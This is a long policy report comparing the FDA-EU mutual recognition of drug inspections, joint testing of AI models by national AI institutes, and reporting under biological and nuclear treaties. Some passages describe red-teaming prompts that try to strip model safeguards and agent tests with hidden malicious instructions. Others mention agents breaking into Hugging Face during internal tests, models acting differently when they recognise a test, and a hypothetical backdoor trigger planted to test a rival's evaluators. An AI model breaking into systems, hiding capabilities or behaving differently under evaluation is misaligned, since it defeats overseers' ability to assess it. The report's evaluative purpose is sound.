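*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019), by Abdoo, an FDA official, reports that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. It also reports that European authorities had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request and the FDA 14 at theirs. GAO found that European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in the 2019 fiscal year and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA did 1,065 drug inspections in 2023, so without the reports it would have had to do almost a fifth more inspections to cover the same plants.

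FDA inspections fell everywhere during the pandemic, and a staff shortage kept the total 36% lower in 2023 than in 2019. Comparing countries helps to separate the agreement's effect from these other causes. The FDA did not recognise Germany until near the end of the 2019 fiscal year, and none of the other countries below had an agreement with the FDA before 2023.

| Country | FDA inspections, 2019 | FDA inspections, 2023 | Change |
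|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 20 | −71% |
| Canada | 70 | 33 | −53% |
| China | 167 | 90 | −46% |
| Japan | 51 | 32 | −37% |
| India | 305 | 212 | −30% |
| Switzerland | 29 | 37 | +28% |

The fall was steepest in Germany, which suggests that recognition did replace visits. But Germany is only one country, and the FDA chooses plants partly by risk, so the difference may have other causes too.

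Both sides also hoped to move inspectors to riskier places. FDA officials told GAO that a larger share of foreign trips now went to India and China because fewer were needed in Europe. But the two countries' share of foreign inspections barely changed, from 48% in 2019 to 49% in 2023, and the number of inspections fell in both. Recognition may have prevented a larger fall, but it did not increase inspections there. It may also have worsened the staff shortage, because travel was the main reason inspectors quit, and long trips to Asia had become a larger part of that travel.

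The FDA's latest figures conflict. In its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, the FDA told Congress that it had recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators in the 2025 fiscal year, but its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts only 61. The larger figure includes veterinary medicines, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The quality report for 2024 gave a record 198, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*, so the use of partners' inspections may have grown sharply or fallen by more than two-thirds.

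EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) reports that drug companies had 25% fewer inspections than in 2015–2019 and credits the EU-US agreement with a positive effect. EFPIA, a European association of research-based drug makers, wants regulators to rely on each other more, and its survey does not separate the agreement's effect from that of staff shortages.

These figures don't measure whether medicines became safer. Abdoo reported that a committee of the US National Academies, which examined such agreements around the world at the FDA's request, found surprisingly little data on how well they worked. It would help to compare recalls from factories that only European authorities inspect with recalls from similar factories that the FDA still inspects.

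### Keeping the right to look

Under mutual recognition, each side can check the other's inspections rather than rely on a certificate alone. If a regulator asks for a report on a routine inspection, its partner must send it within 30 days. The regulator can question the partner, which normally consults the inspectors, and can reject a report if it is inconsistent or if product defects cast doubt on it. It can also ask for a new inspection on a specific problem. The partner has 15 days to say whether it will do one, and if it declines, the regulator can do the inspection itself.

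Either side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, though such visits are supposed to be exceptional. It must notify the other authority in writing, and that authority may send its own inspectors along. FDA officials told GAO that they might inspect in Europe after a tip from a confidential informant, for example, or when a court case was likely. The FDA also still inspects factories before approving new drugs. The two sides had begun planning to recognise each other's pre-approval inspections, but had put the work on hold by 2021, according to the trade article *Despite MRA*.

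A regulator can more easily recognize its partner's inspections if it keeps the right to carry out its own. It can start with reasonable confidence in its partner's competence, rather than near certainty, because it can still investigate when something looks wrong.

Either side can also suspend its recognition of a single authority, giving its reasons in writing. It then no longer has to accept that authority's new reports, though it keeps accepting the old ones unless it sees a danger to health. Without this option, if the FDA seriously doubted one country's inspectors, it would have to either tolerate the problem or threaten the whole agreement.

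Recognised European authorities must be audited again every five to six years, and the FDA may observe. If six years pass without an audit, the FDA can do one itself. The two sides also run an alert system for recalls, counterfeit medicines and similar problems, so they don't have to wait for an audit to learn of them.

### What recognition would require for AI

Recognition is useful only where the rules are similar. The United States regulates sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, but European countries treat them as cosmetics, so there may be no European drug inspection for the FDA to accept. Similarly, if country A requires tests of whether an AI model could help build a biological weapon and country B does not, A cannot rely on B's regulator for those tests. This would be true even if both countries were excellent at conformity assessment, which means checking that an AI product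 meets legal requirements.

Regulators also need each other's inspection reports to contain enough evidence to use. The FDA once received a three-page report from a regulator outside its recognition agreements and found that it contained too little evidence. Assessing a regulator thoroughly also takes a lot of work. The FDA has not sought agreements with Norway and Iceland, which have mature systems, because too few of their factories supply the American market to justify the effort. AI regulators would have fewer counterparts to assess, because few countries have companies that develop frontier models. But they have yet to agree on inspection standards, which the FDA and its partners shared before they started.

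Exchanging secrets might be easier than it first appears, because a model's weights could stay in B. But the regulator's test report might reveal how to get around the model's safeguards, so A would need both a law protecting the report and a record of keeping such material secret. Continuing checks would be harder, because an audit every five or six years would be far too infrequent for AI.

Medicines also show how much recognition depends on political relations. The FDA's mutual recognition agreements are with the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. India and China have more factories supplying the American market than any other foreign countries, but the FDA still sends its own inspectors there. By May 2024 it had carried out 94 unannounced inspections in India as part of a trial, but only 16 in China, where pandemic restrictions, visa procedures and new laws on espionage and national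 security had slowed the work.

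## National AI institutes: testing together and relying on each other's results

No arrangement for frontier AI models is yet like the EU-US agreement on medicine factories. Several governments have AI institutes that test advanced AI models, and some of these institutes have run tests together since 2024. Whether such cooperation comes close to mutual recognition depends on how far governments rely on each other's test results.

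### Four levels of reliance

Country A can rely on country B's institute to four different degrees.

| Level | What A receives from B | What A still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Test questions, software or advice on testing | Run its own tests and judge the results |
| Sharing results | B's findings | Decide how far to believe them, and test again where its law requires it |
| Testing jointly | Part of the work, in a test that both plan | Its own share of the work, and its own judgement of the whole |
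| Legal acceptance | A result that counts under A's law | Check now and then that B's testing is still good |

Mutual recognition requires each government to legally accept the other's results. Countries can reach it without passing through the other levels. A government can accept a foreign certificate even if its experts have never worked with the people who issued it. Two institutes can also test models together for years without either government giving the other's results any legal weight.

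### The international network

The main forum for this cooperation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the Network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

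The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The new name describes a more modest aim. Institutes can agree on how to measure what a model does without agreeing on how much danger to accept, which a regulator has to decide. Members also have their own agendas. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for sound measurement.

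China is not a member of the Network, and no Chinese institute has taken part in its published joint tests. The Network therefore lacks the country that produced about a third of 2025's notable AI models. American institutions produced 59, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Costa Rican co-chair's figures in *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, the United Nations' transcript of a July 2026 meeting. There is interest in similar work in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated evaluations whose evidence others can compare, interpret and review. It also assesses 24 countries and finds most of them better prepared in their institutions than in testing and verification.

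### How far results can differ

The Network's first exercise, in late 2024, is now mostly of historical interest because the model and tests are so old, but it showed how easily honest testers can get different results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9%, against 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

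On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the US team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The teams had deliberately written different prompts. The US team gave more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a rule had set a threshold of 80, the model would have been above it on the US team's score and below it on the other two.

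In tests for dangerous capabilities, this kind of variation can easily create false confidence. A tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate its capabilities, making it seem safer than it is. Lazy, underfunded and dishonest institutes could all report the same reassuring score.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, held in early 2025, which tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Anyone can download the weights of both models. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore's institute ran all the tests. Many of the prompts were meant to get help with crimes or to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

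Another AI model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The AI grader often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

National law affected the grading too. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and Canada's graders pointed out that it had expired there in 2016. A model could therefore fail the test for helping with a request that was lawful in Canada.

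The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email. Every member except the United States took part. In the half led by Singapore, the institutes checked whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file, or handled an ordinary task safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two models passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%.

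The larger model's average pass rate was about 46%. At that rate, with 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so several of the differences between languages mean little. Grading added more uncertainty. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%, and the AI graders were usually more lenient. Even the human-graded figures vary within the report, with the larger model's pass rate in English listed as 57.1% in Canada's contribution and 60% in France's.

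An agent can also score well on a safety test because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often failed to finish a harmful task because they couldn't operate the tools. The team expected these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In the other half of the exercise, led by the UK, the British, EU and Australian institutes tested the hacking skill of two open models on 119 practice problems from two collections, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text the model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. These findings are more encouraging for mutual recognition than the 2024 result, though Seah and colleagues warn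 that a limit set too low could understate the abilities of stronger models.

How an institute counts repeated attempts matters more. For 57% of the problems in the easier collection, one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. One institute might report 20% and another 89%, and both would be right. The 89% is the more relevant figure when an attacker can keep trying.

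Seah and colleagues' summary also contradicts their analysis. In the analysis, one model did worse as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, while the other was largely unaffected. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and a foreign regulator who received only the summary could not have noticed the contradiction.

An institute can take part in a joint test without running any models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. They could not tell whether the two countries had chosen this role. Either way, an institute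 that has only written questions and graded answers has less experience for judging another institute's tests.

The models that the Network has named were all publicly available, so nobody had to reveal a secret to test them. Testing an unreleased model requires more trust. In 2024, the US and UK institutes ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests" on OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before its release. They shared the work, but neither government agreed to accept the other's findings in place of its own.

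### The guidance of July 2026

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. The Network advises them to decide exactly what they want to measure before they start, and to check that the test measures it. They should adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only from a separate set that they have not looked at. They should also validate AI graders against human judgements on a sample, keep full logs, and record the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

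The Network lets evaluators prompt each model differently to measure its best performance, as long as they score all the answers the same way. This is sensible, but it lets one institute try harder than another. With good records, an institute could at least find out why its result differed from another's, as the three teams did in 2024.

Much of the evidence needed for a decision about release falls outside the guidance. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, such as making a weapon. It leaves agents mostly to other publications, though UK AISI says members will give them particular attention next. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so A and B could both follow it and still disagree about whether a model's knowledge of biology is acceptable. The Network acknowledges that a model may behave differently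 when it recognises a test, and researchers can't yet reliably measure this recognition if the model doesn't mention it.

Secrecy limits sharing even among members. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly but withhold details such as test data on biological weapons. One institute would most need those details to judge whether another's test was any good.

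### Agreements that come closer to recognition

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will exchange testing methods and information about frontier models. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Like the Paris Declaration's provisions on publishing test findings, the partnership belongs at the levels of sharing methods and results. The two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations. They also want compatible standards to "enable recognition" of good security practices, but Britain has not promised to accept a Canadian test in place of its own.

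The EU's AI Act already provides a legal way to accept foreign assessments. For some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones, a developer needs a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. Article 39 lets a body from outside the EU do this work if the EU has an agreement with its home country and the body meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. A certificate from a Canadian body, for example, could then be valid in Germany.

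Under Article 39, however, the foreign body would apply European rules. The EU trusts the FDA further, accepting inspections that the FDA carries out under American rules. Article 39 is also of little use for frontier models, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, without notified bodies. The EU does not appear to have made such an agreement for AI with any country.

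Certificates for management systems are more easily recognised abroad. A company can hire a certifier to check whether it follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including how they assign responsibility and assess risks. A national accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service, assesses the certifier. Under a long-standing international arrangement, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Bodies from both the United States and China belong to it, so this is one of the few existing forms of recognition that could work between the two main rivals in AI.

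But this kind of certificate shows only that a company has suitable procedures, and a company with excellent procedures may still release a dangerous model. ICAO's audits found a similar gap between countries' aviation laws and their actual oversight. The arrangement also doesn't require any government to accept the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

### Britain's access to American models

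AISI is best known for testing models before their release, but in September 2026 it lost some of its access to them. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

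The Telegraph then reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Access had been in doubt for 17 days.

AISI could do little about this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only new legislation could change this. If a developer had released a model during those 17 days, AISI could still have tested the public version, but not in time to report a problem before the release. The developer would also have had less reason to give AISI a version without safeguards, which testers need to find out what a model can do.

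A law would solve only part of the problem. Britain could ban the sale of models that AISI had not tested, much as the FDA can block imports from a factory. But a developer might delay its model's release in Britain, or the US government might forbid the developer to give AISI the model. Placing British evaluators inside the companies would also need the US government's consent. Britain's market also gives it less leverage than the American market gives the FDA.

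A recognition agreement might have helped, because Britain could have relied on the American review while it waited. But Britain would have needed the full findings and reason to believe that US officials would tell it about a serious flaw in a leading American product. A review meant to protect US systems might also have left out questions that mattered to Britain.

### Private auditors as a common source

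Governments that won't rely on each other's institutes might still accept the same private auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, such as a model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, so they could notice dangers that a test before release would miss, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

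Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, which is the assurance one country needs if it thinks another's developers may be hiding something. Today's audits are better suited to countries that already trust each other's companies to be honest.

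Companies may also shop around for a lenient auditor, particularly if they pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, along with an accreditation programme and a body that can hold auditors to account. They model that body on the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For years, China refused to let this board inspect Chinese accounting firms whose clients traded on American stock exchanges. It gave way in 2022, after Congress passed a law that could force those clients off the exchanges. A rival state may therefore let foreigners check its private auditors if the consequences of refusing are serious enough.

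Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before they know what standards to apply. A foreign government that hoped to rely on the audits would need to know how the companies chose the auditors, how much the auditors could see and whether it would receive their reports.

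### Whether A should accept B's tests

At the UN meeting in July, the Costa Rican co-chair proposed that countries build pathways towards mutual recognition of AI testing, auditing and certification. For a country without an institute, recognising other countries' results may be the only way to get official evidence about a model before its citizens start using it. Mutual recognition would also save time. If ten institutes took turns and each needed two weeks with a new model, the last would finish after 20 weeks, when the developer might already have replaced the model. If they all tested at once, the developer would have to support ten teams.

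Tests run by others may poorly suit the countries that depend on them. In the third joint exercise, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues therefore recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would cost more than accepting the results, but it would help a country decide which results to accept.

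One objection is that the tests are too immature to recognise, since AI institutes are still working out how to test agents. The same term can also mean different things in different places. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the United Nations meeting that "transparency" in an international standard means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it means providing evidence such as system logs. A could respond by recognising only the more mature tests, as the FDA recognised Slovakia for only some inspections. For example, it might accept B's results on multiple-choice questions about biology but continue to run its own tests of the safeguards.

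Models also change after testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that the conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A could accept B's result only for a specific version of a model with specific safeguards, and require a new test after any major change. This would address the problem, but frequent retesting would use up much of the time that recognition is meant to save.

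Recognition could also reward leniency. A factory can't move to get a gentler inspector, but a developer can give any institute access to a model over the internet. If A accepted results from many countries, developers would have a reason to choose the institute that found the fewest problems, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies might be willing to run a lenient institute. Its testers could miss problems without lying, just by prompting the model half-heartedly. A could require developers to use the institute in their home country, but that country's government may want its own companies to succeed. A better safeguard is for A to receive B's logs, so that its experts can see how hard B's testers tried, and to have access to the same model to rerun some of the tests. Given Britain's experience, A should have a written agreement guaranteeing that access.

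Suppose A and B are allies, and A has carried out an equivalence assessment of B's institute. With logs and some retesting, A would have good evidence that the required tests took place and reasonable evidence that they could find the dangerous capabilities. To know that the deployed model was the one tested, A would also need B's institute to keep a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with those of later versions. None of this would help much with undeclared models, which B's institute may not know about either.

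If A and B are rivals, A has little reason to trust B's institute. The two institutes could still test open models together, because each can download the same weights and check the other's figures without revealing secrets. A could train a dangerous skill into an open model, hide it behind a trigger and see whether B's testers found it. A would then know more about how competent B's institute was, but not whether B would report such a skill if it found one in its own models.

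## Reporting without inspection: biological weapons and nuclear safety

Rivals that don't trust each other's test results may still agree to report to each other. Reporting takes few resources and doesn't require governments to let foreign officials into a laboratory or power station. Governments have relied mainly on one another's reports for decades under the Biological Weapons Convention and two nuclear safety treaties, with very different results.

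### What countries report about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had 189 parties in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). No international organisation checks whether the parties comply, and the Support Unit, a UN office that they pay for, has only four staff positions. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia requested an investigation into American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted it down.

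In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each government is supposed to submit a return on these confidence-building measures by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes the forms, which the parties last changed substantially in 1991, although they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. The last column below lists possible ways to check each form, though the parties have no duty to carry out these checks.

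| Form | What a government reports | What others could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with very high safety standards, and biological defence programmes | Satellite images, budgets, scientific papers |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | News, hospital records, World Health Organization data |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | Scientific journals |
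| E | Laws and other measures that put the treaty into effect | Published laws |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Archives, former staff |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people | Licences and company records |

The treaty does not require the returns, so they are not declarations in the strict sense. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) note that the parties first described the measures as "politically binding" and still disagree about whether they have to take part. A government that files nothing may therefore break a political promise without breaking the treaty.

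### Who files and who reads

Participation was low for decades. Feakes (2023) gives yearly counts of returns in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*. Only 17 countries, or 16% of the parties, filed in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003, and first exceeded half of the parties in 2021. It reached a record 113 in 2024. The latest count is 108 returns by 12 September 2025, or 57% of the parties, and the Support Unit expected a new record by the end of the year.

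Training probably explains part of the recent rise. According to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of talks in Geneva, the Support Unit had trained 1,888 people since 2022. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The training relies on voluntary donations, and the unit warned that progress could reverse without them.

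Filing more returns does not help much if few officials read them. The Support Unit polled about 60 officials who handle BWC matters for their governments, and 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' returns, while only 7% looked regularly. The unit has no mandate to analyse the content. Outside researchers could do some of this analysis, but about 65% of governments that filed in 2025 let only other parties to the convention see their returns. Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts, judge that the returns have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance.

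### The Soviet Union's secret programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Around the time the treaty entered into force, the Soviet government built up Biopreparat, an organisation that made drugs and vaccines as a cover for weapons research. At its height, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

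Other governments had some clues. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but had no right to inspect the site and could not disprove the Soviet explanation.

The annual returns did not expose the Soviet weapons programme. Feakes lists Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's seat, among only nine countries that had filed every year since 1987. The worst known violator of the treaty was therefore filing returns while breaking it for at least the first five years.

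The key evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992. In 1992 Russia admitted on the new Form F that offensive work had continued until that March, but American and British officials thought the account was incomplete. The three governments agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before the Western experts had seen Russia's main military laboratories. The US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as evidence that the treaty relied too heavily on self-reporting.

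### Why the inspection protocol failed

After these revelations, the parties began negotiating a protocol to give the BWC legally binding checks. By 2001 the chair of the talks had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities, set up an international organisation whose staff would visit some of them, and allowed a party to request an investigation of a suspected breach.

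In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and the approach behind it. It argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defence programmes. The first objection had some merit. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff may be able to clean it before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could easily have missed a small laboratory. A programme as large as the Soviet one would have been harder to hide, because its managers would have had to explain many buildings and get thousands of workers to tell the same story.

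Other governments also had objections, but the United States' rejection ended the talks. The negotiators worked by consensus, so a single government could block the result. CBW Events (2025), a publisher of daily reports on the BWC, points out that the group could otherwise have continued, as several delegates wanted. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year and never agreed on a final declaration.

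The parties took up verification again in 2023 through a new working group. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally to 93.5% of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because the remaining text contains some of the hardest disputes and any government can still reject the whole report. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the outcome in 2027.

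Even if the current talks succeed, they would not bring inspectors. The parties broadly agree that the 2027 conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but they disagree about its scope. The United States wanted it to focus on the bans on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty. In August the United States also questioned references to legally binding measures. It has invited countries to join an American-led effort to use AI in verifying the BWC, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary by the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

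Requiring consensus can also delay routine business. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting could not adopt its programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

### Warning other countries of a nuclear accident

The Soviet government also kept quiet after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and Swedish scientists realised that the contamination had come from abroad. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. The delay meant neighbouring countries lost two days when they could have begun measuring radiation and protecting their food.

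Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl accident. It covers civilian and military reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material, among other things. A country must give notice of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. Countries do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily.

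The country must notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, any countries that the accident has affected or might affect. The first notice gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The country must then send what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public, with updates as the situation develops. The IAEA passes the information to other governments and international organisations.

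The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours, and the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement about whether the release could matter abroad. Both make it easier for a government to stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium at levels too low to harm anyone there. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country has acknowledged the release.

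### Reviewing one another's nuclear safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is meant to prevent accidents at civilian nuclear power stations on land. It sets broad duties, such as having a regulator that is effectively separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years, each party must submit a report on how it meets these duties, and the other parties review it. They have no right to inspect one another's power stations.

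For the latest review, reports were due by 1 September 2025, written questions from other parties by 15 December, and answers by 16 March 2026. In April, delegates met in Vienna for two weeks and split into seven groups, each including countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each country was supposed to present its report to its group and answer further questions. The group then agreed on a review, which could name "challenges" for the country to deal with, suggestions, and good practices for others to copy. Countries are expected to explain in their next report what they have done about the challenges and suggestions.

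The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records that the parties sent 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79. Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report, 11 submitted one late and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power station, so every party with one filed a report, although China's was late. Coverage is much better than for the BWC returns, at least among the countries that matter most.

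Nuclear safety reports are also more open to the public. The IAEA publishes each one 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects, whereas a BWC return becomes public only if the government chooses to release it.

This kind of review cannot resolve some problems. Ukraine reported in 2026 that it could meet its duties only partially, because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in its war with Russia, which has occupied the plant since 2022. Britain argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Russia's presence was preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. Some parties disagreed about how to report on Zaporizhzhia, and the meeting could do little more than record the dispute.

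### Whether the reviews change anything

The 2026 groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions, so governments do receive criticism. These numbers do not show how many problems governments fixed, or whether they would have fixed them without the reviews. The groups work by consensus and include the country under review, which probably softens the wording. Delegates noticed that different groups still applied different standards, despite new checklists meant to prevent this.

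Japan's experience suggests that a serious weakness can survive repeated review. Before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This was hard to reconcile with the duty to keep regulation separate from promotion, yet it lasted through four review meetings. Japan set up an independent regulator only in 2012. The reviews may have strengthened the case of Japanese officials who wanted reform, but they did not lead to reform before the accident.

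After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to strengthen its safety rules, including on improvements to older power stations. The parties did not agree, and in 2015 they instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which sets out similar principles but is not legally binding. Countries now describe in their reports how they apply these principles. Peer review can therefore keep attention on a goal that governments would not accept as law, but there is little evidence that it makes power stations safer. At their 2026 meeting, the parties ordered a survey on how effective the process is. The survey may show whether governments find the process useful, but it is unlikely to settle whether the process prevents accidents.

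### When a report gives assurance

A report gives little assurance if a country breaking the rules would file the same one. Suppose country A thinks there is an 80% chance that country B is keeping a rule, and B then reports that it is complying. If B would report this whether or not it was true, A should still think the chance is 80%.

Now suppose A can check the report against another source. The check would expose a cheat with probability *d* and never wrongly accuse an honest country. If B passes, A should multiply the odds that B is honest by 1/(1 − *d*). Passing a check that catches half of all cheats raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Passing one that catches nine in ten raises them to 40 to 1, or about 98%.

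The chance of detection explains much of the difference between biological weapons and nuclear accidents. A large release of radiation crosses borders, and neighbours can measure it within days whatever the government says. A laboratory that grows anthrax may look from outside like one that makes vaccines. Reports on nuclear safety fall between the two in how easily other governments can check them. Foreign governments can't easily see whether a regulator is doing its job, but many countries invite international experts to review their power stations or regulators. Countries are supposed to describe in their national reports what they have done about the experts' findings, so other governments can compare the reports with those findings.

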